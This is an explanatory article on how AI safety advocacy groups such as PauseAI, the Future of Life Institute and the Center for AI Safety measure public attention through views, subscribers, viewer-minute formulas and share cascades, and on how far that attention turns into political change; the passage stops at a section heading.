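# How AI safety campaigns measure public attention, and how much of it becomes political change

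## What AI safety campaigns ask for and how they expect to get it

AI safety campaigns try to get governments and companies to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence. They grew out of a small research field that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. Until about 2023, most people in that field worked away from public view, inside AI companies, think tanks and government offices. Since then, several groups have appealed to the general public. They measure their progress by counting views, shares, news stories, poll answers, signatures, marchers and lawmakers who agree with them. It is much less clear how far an increase in one of these leads to an increase in the next, or how often any of them leads to a change in law.

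Most of the campaigns are about superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several leading companies say they intend to build it. Campaigners argue that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that losing control could be permanent and could even lead to human extinction. Many also warn of nearer harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and the concentration of power in a few firms. Many people dispute the premise, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in drive to preserve itself.

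The campaigns' demands vary in strength. A pause would stop companies from training more powerful models for a time, but let them keep and sell the ones they have. A ban on superintelligence would have no end date and would stay in place until conditions for lifting it were met. Binding rules would let development continue under legal duties, such as outside testing or liability for harm. Because a company or country that stops alone may fall behind, many campaigns ask for a treaty. PauseAI, a largely volunteer network, wants a treaty that halts the training of the most capable systems everywhere, with verification and a standing body to enforce it. At its march through London in February 2026, it asked the chief executives of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a smaller first step (PauseAI, 2026).

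### The groups and their methods

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 with about 35 staff in the United States and Europe, became known for its open letters. So did the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which also does research. Open letters rely on the authority of well-known signers. Reporters write about the names, and the public hears the message from someone it already recognises. In autumn 2026 the center partnered with online video creators who together have more than 300 million subscribers. Their joint statement, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The sign-up form asks Americans for a postal code so that the organisers can send each signature to the signer's representative.

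PauseAI builds local chapters. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and by October 2026 it had groups in 17 countries, whose members march, hand out leaflets and write to their MPs. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. ControlAI briefs lawmakers directly on extinction risk and measures its results by how many politicians publicly back its position. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, relies on books and talks. Its best-known recent book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

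Two further groups favour direct action, disrupting the industry in person. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain around the turn of 2026, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. It has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, the Guardian reported in an October 2026 article available as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Its members interrupt industry dinners and conferences. The organisers say in Pull The Plug's *About Us* that they are not anti-AI. They want the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, juries of ordinary people who hear from experts, and to carry out what the juries decide. The demand is about who decides, so an assembly could in principle vote for faster development.

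Stop AI has focused on OpenAI in San Francisco, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its style to Extinction Rebellion's. In August 2026 a protester went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, apparently the first anti-AI campaigner jailed for direct action. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

Despite these differences, the groups sometimes endorse the same document. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Its many demands include a halt to the superintelligence race and, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), off-switches, labels on AI-made content, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Framing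 means choosing which harm to put first in a message, and a teachers' union and an extinction-risk group would probably choose differently.

### Three public letters

The first of the big letters, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. It called on all AI labs to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) exempted other research and products already on the market. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

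Yudkowsky wrote that the letter asked for too little and that the halt should be indefinite. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, thought it focused on science fiction and neglected harms that were already happening. Bill Gates declined to sign, saying that a pause by one group would not solve the problem.

No lab paused, and a year later the institute's own director wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. He also listed what governments had done in the meantime: President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a British summit at Bletchley Park, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. The letter had also asked for new regulators and outside audits, but it may have contributed a lot to these measures or almost nothing. The European Commission had proposed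 the AI Act in April 2021, nearly two years before the letter, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had given every government a reason to look at AI.

The Center for AI Safety took a very different approach on 30 May 2023, publishing a single sentence that proposed no policy. It said the world should treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives the purpose as creating common knowledge, so that people with private worries would learn how many others shared them. Tech Newsday's *AI experts advocate mitigating extinction risk* (2023) counted just over 350 signatories at its release, about one for every ninety on the March letter.

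But the 350 signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). No leader of Meta signed. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". Five months later he hosted the Bletchley summit. Critics asked why people who feared extinction kept building the technology, and suspected that they wanted publicity or rules that would suit the largest firms. The companies did keep building it, and their leaders could sign the statement without promising anything because it contained no demands.

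The Future of Life Institute restored the demand in the third letter, published on 22 October 2025, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with Prince Harry, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. It also lists Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two leading figures on the American right. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the organisers chose Bannon and Beck in the hope of appealing to President Trump's base while his staff worked to loosen limits on AI.

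Sources differ on how many people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures. By mid-2026 the statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the institute's main website has shown 134,015. Different dates or merged petitions might explain the gap, but a reader who saw only the 50,000 and 134,015 figures would infer growth that the 71,390 figure makes doubtful.

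The White House did not change its policy, and in autumn 2026 Trump said that he wanted AI companies to "self-police". But in July 2026 over 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways of slowing development, as Shivam reported in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. In September world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the superintelligence race. Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call in *Statement* and asked for practical solutions. None of this amounts to the prohibition that the signatories wanted.

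### From a view to a lawmaker

Most of these campaigns assume roughly the same chain of events. People see a message and some of them share it, journalists cover it, and the coverage brings in more people. Opinion shifts, and a fraction of those who now agree sign something, write to a representative or join a march. Lawmakers who hear from enough of them respond. In September 2026 a Pull the Plug member climbed onto a chair at an AI conference in London and denounced the industry. Her outburst drew 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post covered it. This example covers sharing and media coverage, but several steps remain between those and a vote in Parliament.

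The conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who go on to the next. Suppose a campaign's video gets ten million views in the United States, including views from shares and news sites. Every rate below is invented.

| Stage | Share that goes on | Number left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views of the video | | 10,000,000 |
| Separate people (each saw it twice on average) | 50% | 5,000,000 |
| Watched long enough to learn the demand | 10% | 500,000 |
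| Agree with the demand | 60% | 300,000 |
| Sign the petition | 2% | 6,000 |
| Also write to their representative | 5% | 300 |
| Get a meeting | 10% | 30 |
| Lawmaker publicly backs the demand | 10% | 3 |

The last number in the table is the first multiplied by every rate: 10,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3. The result is small because the losses compound, though no single step looks disastrous and 60% agreement would look good in a headline. Doubling any one rate doubles the result. If one signer in ten wrote a letter instead of one in twenty, the gain would equal that from another ten million views.

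Real campaigns are more complicated than this. The rates depend on one another, because a video that spreads beyond the people already interested will usually reach viewers who are less likely to act. Lawmakers may also respond only when they receive enough letters. Three hundred letters spread over the 435 districts of the House of Representatives average less than one per district, which an office can easily ignore, while the same letters from ten districts average thirty each. Finally, a political effect is a change that would not have happened without the campaign. Some of the three converts might have backed the demand anyway, so the true figure could be one or zero.

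People can also enter the chain halfway down. PauseAI's Australian branch reports that a member of parliament offered a meeting in response to a single letter from a volunteer in Tasmania. ControlAI's briefings start near the bottom of the table, although the group also tries to win over the general public, partly through a widely read newsletter. PauseAI's leaders expect little to move from top to bottom for long periods, until a shock creates a brief opportunity that only an existing movement can use. On that view, a year spent training chapter leaders may be worth more than a viral video, though the benefit would be invisible until the shock came. PauseAI's leaders also concede that a treaty needs more than public pressure. Experts and officials would have to agree that a pause is the responsible course, and someone would need to have the technical rules ready.

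### Whether to campaign in public at all

Many people in AI safety doubt that public campaigning is wise. The older approach, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game", relies on expertise and access, and insiders worry that a noisy movement could undermine both. They have used this approach to help shape Biden's executive order, the British AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

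The writer Anton Leicht makes this case most directly. He expects "reductive overtones" to capture a mass movement, which would then confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals, and he fears that officials will associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, predicts that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would attract passionate people who misunderstand the problem. He gives the example of the quarrel over how much water data centres use. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances, which suggests some dilution already. A related worry is that more skilled political operators will redirect the public anger that campaigns stir up towards rules that protect the biggest companies from competition.

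Violence makes the concern about association more serious. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist, who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence after the first incident. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the extremism scholar Mauro Lubrano warned against conflating people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. Officials may not distinguish between them so carefully. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, calls even non-violent direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets the labs portray the whole movement as criminal.

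Campaigners largely share their critics' fear of polarisation, in which AI safety becomes one party's cause. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says that this happened to climate change in America and that his movement must avoid it "at all costs". Avoiding polarisation is one reason to want Bannon and Rice on the same letter.

The campaigners' main reply is that lawmakers who are privately convinced still do nothing because their voters aren't asking them to act. PauseAI's leaders say that at a conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, because the story comes from the group it favours, and asking for more public support can also be a polite way to decline. The industry's political spending is a stronger reason to seek public support. In August 2025 investors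 and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry, and expert briefings alone are a weak response to that. Campaigners also cite California's SB 1047 as a moderate bill that still failed. The 2024 bill would have required safety plans, audits and whistleblower protection from developers of very large models. Several leading companies fought it, and the governor vetoed it.

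Governments do sometimes act without public pressure, however, and PauseAI's leaders have backed away from claiming that they never do. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for some weeks, though no mass movement had demanded it. PauseAI's leaders make the narrower claim that a lasting, binding and international pause needs an organised public behind it, because the next administration can undo a measure imposed overnight. Insiders won Biden's executive order in October 2023, for example, and Trump rescinded it. A large movement might not have saved the order, since the American climate movement, which is far larger than the one for AI safety, has struggled to keep its own gains.

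## Reach: what a view counts and what it costs

Reach is how many people a message is shown to, and for how long. Campaigns usually report it in views, because platforms publish view counts for free. A view, or impression, is one display of a post or video, though platforms count displays in different ways.

X has shown a view counter under posts since December 2022. The counter goes up whenever a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user scrolls past it. Someone who sees a post twice can count twice, and authors' views of their own posts count too. X counts video views separately, and each one requires two seconds of playback with at least half of the player on screen.

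TikTok counts a view as soon as a video starts to play, and counts replays too. YouTube adopted much the same rule for Shorts, its short vertical videos, at the end of March 2025. Before that, a viewer had to watch for a minimum time that YouTube never published. Creators can still see the stricter count in their private statistics as "engaged views". YouTube doesn't publish a threshold for ordinary videos either. It does publish one for skippable advertisements, which count as viewed after thirty seconds, at the end if the advertisement is shorter, or when the viewer clicks.

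A million views can therefore stand for very different amounts of attention. If a post on X holds each reader for one second, a million views come to about 280 hours. If people watch a third of a ten-minute YouTube video on average, a million views come to about 55,000 hours, or 200 times as much. Watch time, the total time people spent watching, captures this difference, but platforms mostly show it only to the account's owner. The same is true of unique viewers, the platform's estimate of how many different people viewed something. The 150 million views of an Anthropic resignation in September 2026 count displays, and outsiders cannot convert them into a number of people.

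### Three hundred million subscribers

A subscriber is an account that follows a channel. A subscription is free and lasts until the user cancels it, so the subscriber count includes people who lost interest years ago.

Team Human, the campaign by video creators with 300 million combined subscribers, launched on 3 October 2026. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* puts the number of creators at more than 60, but five of them account for more than half of the subscribers. According to the figures in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, those five channels have 165 million subscribers combined, including 83.1 million for the science entertainer Mark Rober, who has the most.

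Adding these figures up counts some people more than once. If two channels have ten million subscribers each and three million people follow both, the channels reach 17 million people, not 20 million. A teenager who follows Rober, MinuteEarth and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt is counted three times in Team Human's total, and many viewers of popular science probably follow more than one such channel. Only YouTube could work out the overlap across sixty channels. Outsiders can say only that the number of separate accounts is between 83.1 million, if every other channel's subscribers also followed Rober, and the full 300 million, if nobody followed two channels. Neither extreme is realistic, but the wide range shows that the total is an imprecise measure of reach.

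Also, not every subscriber hears about the campaign, because a creator can sign the statement without making a video about it, and subscribers miss many of the videos a channel makes. The Center for AI Safety named three creators who published videos for the launch: Lindsay Nikole, Kyle Hill and Species. Hill has 2.83 million subscribers, and Species had a little over 300,000 earlier in the year. Others posted too, but the audience for the campaign's own videos was probably a small part of 300 million.

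Diario TI warned in *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) that the 300 million subscriptions were neither unique people nor signatures. The number of signatures would be far more informative, but neither Team Human nor the Center for AI Safety appears to have published it. The center has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn, so a count may follow. The subscriber total is consistent with very different counts. If one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, the campaign would have 300,000, more than double the highest figure for the 2025 statement on superintelligence. At one in ten thousand, it would have 30,000, about as many as the 2023 pause letter.

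### The price of a viewer minute

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed a more careful measure in September 2025. Chen works at Manifund, a platform for charitable grants that has funded several AI safety videos, and Abramovitch hands out some of its money. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, wanted donors to be able to compare AI safety projects as the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

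*views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm*

Dividing the result by the cost in dollars gives a channel's score.

| Term | Meaning | Range or default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share watched | How much of the video an average viewer watches | 33% where the creator supplied no data |
| Qa, quality of audience | How much a viewer's attention matters, with a random member of humanity at 1 | Usually 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
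| Qf, fidelity of message | How well the video conveys something important, with an average Robert Miles video at 1 | Usually 0.01 to 10 |
| Qm, alignment of message | How close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to send | −1 to 1 |
| Cost | Spending, plus unpaid work at a market wage, minus income from advertisements and sponsors | No fixed range |

Qa rises with a viewer's influence, wealth or talent. An audience of only the American president might score a billion. Qf compares a video with those of Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years. If an evaluator would trade three minutes of another video for one minute of Miles's, that video's Qf is one third. Qm explicitly depends on the evaluator's values. An evaluator who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and thinks "pause AI" is half as good a message, would give a pause video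 0.5. A video urging faster development might get −1, so every minute watched would count against it.

A hypothetical twelve-minute video with 100,000 views gets 400,000 viewer minutes if people watch a third of it on average. With a Qa of 4, a Qf of 0.5 and a Qm of 0.75, the quality factors multiply to 1.5, which raises the total to 600,000 quality-adjusted minutes. If the video cost $5,000, it scores 120 per dollar.

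Chen and Abramovitch estimate that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. Channels that earn money from their videos scored best, as did well-produced videos of five to thirty minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips scored worse.

For comparison, they calculated what attention costs elsewhere. A thirty-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans. That is 60 million viewer minutes, or 7.5 per dollar, which they rounded to 8. They then multiplied by three to get 24, because Americans have more money and influence than the average human. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs three cents for a view of about 15 seconds, which also works out to about 8 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. Paying people the world's average wage of $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

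On these figures, a good channel delivers six to twelve times as many quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar as a Super Bowl advertisement. The comparison favors the advertisement by leaving out its production cost and, in effect, treating half a minute of advertising as equal to half a minute of Miles. But much of the channels' lead comes from the quality factors. Before adjusting for quality, Chen and Abramovitch put Miles's total at about 31.6 million viewer minutes for roughly $1 million, or 32 per dollar, about four times the unadjusted Super Bowl figure. They then gave his audience a Qa of 12.

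### Disputes over the inputs

The creators Chen and Abramovitch scored soon began correcting them. Michaël Trazzi, who posts interviews and clips under the name The Inside View, replied that their figure for his TikTok minutes was too low by a factor of ten and that they had counted too many weeks of his work. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389.

Abramovitch defended the higher cost because Trazzi had counted only the four weeks covered by a grant, at $2,000 a week, though he had been posting for about thirteen. Abramovitch argued that if unpaid weeks counted as free, creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. Trazzi accepted the figure and recalculated. The minutes in the first two rows below follow from the other two columns.

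| Version | Viewer minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original estimate | about 430,000 | $24,000 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction | about 3.1 million | $8,000 | 389 |
| Trazzi's later total at Abramovitch's cost | 4.15 million | $26,000 | 160 |

Trazzi at first called the 18 and the 389 quality-adjusted, but his later calculations treat 18 as the unadjusted figure. The adjustment matters because the two sides also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch and Chen had given the TikTok clips an overall weight of 0.1, which would turn 160 into 16. Trazzi scored his ten most popular clips individually and got about 1.0, which leaves the 160 unchanged. He had started at 2.0 and halved that after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok absorb much. So even after the two men had agreed on the cost, the same count of minutes could produce scores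 that differed by a factor of ten.

Other inputs also changed. Abramovitch had assumed that Rational Animations, an animation studio, cost about $3.5 million, but the studio told him the figure was $4.4 million. He had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, the total for the institute's whole channel. Trazzi estimated that the podcast itself had about one million. Trazzi also thought it was far too high to assume that people watch 33% of a podcast, since they watched only about 12% of his most popular ones.

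Abramovitch answered that he had asked Trazzi for viewer minutes but received views, so he had to estimate the rest. He added that nearly every creator wanted a method that made their own numbers look better. Chen said that the two of them together had about a quarter of a full-time job for the project, and preferred to publish early and correct errors in public. He hoped eventually to have a database that anyone could amend. Publishing early seems reasonable for a first attempt, and the errors would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise. Still, a donor who relied on the first version would have undervalued one creator's watch time roughly ninefold.

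Paid views cause a subtler problem. If a channel buys nearly all its views at a fixed price, and the evaluator credits each view with a third of the video's length, the number of views cancels out:

*(views × ⅓ × length) ÷ (views × price) = ⅓ × length ÷ price*

The score then depends only on the length of the video and the price of the advertisement. An hour-long podcast at three cents a view scores about 670 minutes per dollar (20 minutes ÷ $0.03), more than twice the score of a good channel. If those bought views lasted only 15 seconds each, the true figure is about 8. Abramovitch replied that advertising is a legitimate expense and is already included in the cost. That is a fair answer where he measured watch time, but not where he estimated it from the video's length. Trazzi suggested using the ratio of likes to views as a rough check. In his example, a video with 20,000 views and 50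 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which is 20 to 40 times below normal and suggests that most of the views were bought.

Income can distort the ratio too. The podcast Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000. Using its net cost of about $250,000 instead of its total cost tripled its score. If it had earned $750,000, its net cost would have been zero and its score undefined. Abramovitch acknowledged that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

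The audience factor has the weakest evidence. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and all of them mentioned Miles. Three said they worked in the field because of him. Abramovitch met most of the 50 at Mox, an events space in San Francisco, or at a local social evening, and he conceded that this biased the sample. Trazzi objected that Miles comes to mind first because he started first. He added that even if valuable people watch Miles, it doesn't follow that most people who watch Miles are valuable.

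The underlying disagreement is about what the videos are for. Giving Miles's viewers three times as much weight as Rational Animations' viewers, who got a Qa of 4, is plausible if the aim is to recruit researchers. A campaign that wants votes in Congress would care more about where viewers live and whether they vote, so a retired teacher in a marginal district might count for more than a computer science student abroad. Readers can adjust the formula for this, since Chen and Abramovitch invited them to put in their own weights. But a political campaign cannot simply adopt the reported figure of 150 to 300 minutes per dollar.

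Even with perfect inputs, the score would be the average return on money a channel has already spent, as Abramovitch acknowledged. A donor needs the marginal return, meaning what the next dollar would add. If a channel has produced 200 minutes per dollar so far, but a bigger budget would mostly pay for smoother animation, the next dollar might add only 20 minutes. For a new channel about to find its audience, the next dollar might add more than the average. The list also consisted largely of creators somebody had thought to name, so it probably leaves out channels that spent money and found no audience.

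### Minutes, beliefs and actions

A formula based on minutes watched counts a person's hundredth minute the same as their first. One critic said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour, although the hour produces more minutes (240 million against 200 million). Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but said he would prefer five or six million people watching an hour to 100 million watching two minutes. He asked when anyone had last acted because of a video shorter than a minute. Drew Spartz, who runs Species, supported him with an estimate that sponsors and advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips than for long videos, which suggests that short clips do little to make people act.

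Abramovitch eventually said that what he really wanted to buy was thought, career changes, protests and letters to the government. Watch time doesn't measure any of these, and a viewer can finish a video unconvinced. Trazzi therefore proposed replacing minutes with actions:

*views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful calls to action per view*

Trazzi's main example was a video that the YouTube channel Siliconversations released in May 2025, made solely to get viewers to email their representatives through a ControlAI tool. It produced at least 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a conversion rate of at least 2.5%. A video that ControlAI made with Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but, from what Trazzi had heard from both groups, far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been a conversion rate of only 0.14%. One successful video isn't much to generalise from, its viewers may already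 have been unusually committed, and some may have sent more than one email. But the gap is large, and the video with more views apparently led to fewer emails.

Trazzi admitted that his formula could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. He suggested comparing podcasts only with podcasts and short clips only with short clips, since they serve different purposes. He also proposed two more factors, one for originality and one for whether the video does something that others neglect. Both are reasonable, but they depend on judgement, and the dispute over his TikTok clips shows that two informed people can disagree widely on the judgements already in the formula.

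### Bought reach

Campaigns can also pay for reach. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute began an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The institute said it could spend up to $8 million, starting with six- or seven-figure sums in each state. At Chen and Abramovitch's price for promoted YouTube videos, $8 million would buy about 64 million viewer minutes, or roughly two minutes for each of the five states' approximately 30 million inhabitants. Election-year prices could reduce that.

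In its advertisements, the institute praises the workers who built America and argues that machines cannot take pride in a day's work. An evaluator who cares mainly about a ban on superintelligence might give that message a fairly low Qm, while one who wants any popular demand for AI regulation might give it a 1.

Other groups have paid people who already have audiences. When The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* appeared, all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel from 2025 and 2026 had a combined total of just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration had drawn 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science series SciShow had drawn 1.8 million. How much ControlAI paid is unknown, but Spartz estimates that a sponsor pays roughly $30,000 to $70,000 for a long video with a million views, or three to seven cents a view.

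Several programmes now train and support creators:

- The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a digital media programme that it started in 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month.
- The Frame Fellowship in the Bay Area supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society. Its organisers claim more than 260 pieces and an estimated seven million views in *the quest to find the next big communicators in ai safety*, an average of about 27,000 views each.
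- Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long camp in Berkeley in July 2026, gave nearly 60 creators free lodging on condition that they posted a short video every day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid part of the bill.

In Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, one of the camp's organisers said he hoped for more "views per dollar" than advertising would have bought. The most viewed video in the camp's feed was a sketch about a woman who texts her ex-boyfriend, which had nothing to do with AI. Another participant's video drew more than six million views by debunking false claims about how much water data centres use, so it may have reassured people about AI. Both videos would raise the camp's views per dollar, which shows the weakness of that measure. Chen and Abramovitch's formula would presumably give the sketch a Qm near zero.

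Critics complain that paid posts can look like spontaneous ones. This is usually called astroturfing, which means using money from above to create the appearance of a grassroots movement. When the camp called for applications, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said the people behind it were "fueled by unaccountable dark money". When the reporter put the charge to participants and organisers, most of them shrugged, and one agreed that the camp fitted the technical definition of astroturfing. Another replied that artists have always needed resources, and that audiences respond to them or don't. The organisers said they had told participants that they didn't have to post about AI and were free to dispute the danger. The reporter watched hundreds of the videos and found none that disputed it. Andreessen's own firm had just finished an eight-week training programme for online creators in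 San Francisco.

Some of these arrangements are easier for viewers to see than others. Sponsored videos normally carry a label, and Team Human requires one on videos about AI safety that the Center for AI Safety pays for. It says it paid no creator for joining the campaign itself. Hank Green, whose SciShow made the episode for ControlAI, said he leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us, so a sponsored host doesn't have to agree with the sponsor. Free lodging or a training grant is harder to see because it supports a person rather than a particular post. That is a problem for honesty and also for measurement, because an analyst who tracks public concern by counting posts about AI risk will get a number that partly reflects how much funders spend.

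### How to find out what an advertisement changed

None of these numbers measures whether an advertisement changed anyone's mind. Surveying viewers afterwards doesn't either, because people who watch a video about AI risk to the end were probably more worried than average before it began. A randomised test avoids this problem. The researcher recruits a large group, randomly assigns some people to see the advertisement and the rest to see one about something unrelated, and later asks everyone the same questions. Because the groups were assigned by chance, any difference in their answers beyond ordinary sampling error comes from the advertisement.

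Such a test has to be large, because the effects of advertising are usually small. Suppose 60% of the unexposed group and 62% of the exposed group support a ban on superintelligence. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 percentage points, so the two-point gain could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each, the margin falls to about 1.4 points, which is smaller than the gain.

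The result would let a campaign calculate its cost per supporter gained, a better measure than dollars per minute. If $8 million reached ten million people and raised support by two percentage points, the campaign would have gained 200,000 supporters at $40 each. If a second survey a month later found that half the gain had disappeared, each lasting supporter would have cost $80. Researchers could also track actions, for example by giving each group its own link for emailing a representative.

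The Future of Life Institute could have run a version of this test with whole regions by listing suitable television markets and randomly choosing which ones got the advertisements. Instead it chose five states, several of which were considering AI laws at the time. Opinion there might have shifted anyway, so a later comparison with other states would be hard to interpret. Hardin's announcement mentions no unexposed group. The creator programmes' published results are counts of videos, views and followers, and the contracts their graduates later won.

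## Virality: how a message spreads and how quickly attention fades

A message can reach a million people mostly directly, from one account with a huge following. It can also reach them through ordinary users, who each share it with a few hundred followers, some of whom share it again. Only the second kind of spread is strictly viral, though people call almost anything popular viral. Campaigners hope for virality because it is free and doesn't depend on a celebrity's support. Most large cascades, the chains of shares that start from a single post, combine both kinds of spread.

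Recommendation systems on TikTok and X add a third route by showing users posts that nobody they follow has made or shared. Most research on cascades uses Twitter data from before such feeds became common, so its figures apply only roughly to today's platforms.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. For a post, R is the average number of new sharers that each sharer brings in. If R is 0.5, one starting post brings in half a sharer on average, who brings in a quarter, and so on. The total, counting the person who started it, is

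*1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)*

This gives 2 sharers when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the cascade grows until too few people are left who haven't seen the message or until people lose interest. The last column below assumes that each share brings 200 views, so a million views take 5,000 sharers.

| R | Average sharers per starting post | Starting posts needed for a million views |
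| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,500 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 |

A few long cascades pull the average up to two sharers, so a typical post gets fewer. If users decide independently and each has about the same small chance of sharing, 61% of starting posts get no shares when R is 0.5, and 41% get none when R is 0.9.

R is easy to estimate once a cascade has ended. Every sharer except the one who started the cascade got the message from an earlier sharer, so R is the number of later sharers divided by the number of all sharers. *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* (2011) describes a marketing campaign in which 7,225 people started cascades and 2,002 others passed the message on, which gives an R of 2,002 ÷ 9,227, or about 0.22. Those 2,002 people sent about three messages each, but most of the people they wrote to did not pass the message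 on.

### Measuring the shape of a cascade

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a way to tell a broadcast from a chain. They draw each cascade as a tree, with a point for every person who posted the item and a line from each person to the one they got it from. Structural virality is the average number of lines on the path between two people, taken over all pairs in the tree.

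A cascade of five people contains ten pairs. In a star, one person posts and the other four copy directly from them, so four pairs are one step apart and six are two steps apart. The average distance is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2) ÷ 10 = 1.6 steps. In a chain, each person copies from the one before, so four pairs are one step apart, three are two apart, two are three apart and one is four apart. The average distance is 20 ÷ 10 = 2 steps. For *n* people, the average distance is 2 − 2/*n* in a star and (*n* + 1)/3 in a chain.

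| People in the cascade | Star | Chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 33.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 333.7 |

A pure broadcast therefore never scores above 2, however large it gets. Real cascades in which each sharer brings in a few more people score between the values in the columns.

Counting the steps from the first post to the most distant sharer is simpler than measuring structural virality, but a single long chain can inflate the count. A broadcast to a thousand people with one ten-step tail would score ten, while its structural virality would stay close to 2. Goel and colleagues concede that structural virality can also mislead, because two broadcasts joined by one long path would score high even though nobody would call the result viral.

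### How rare long chains are

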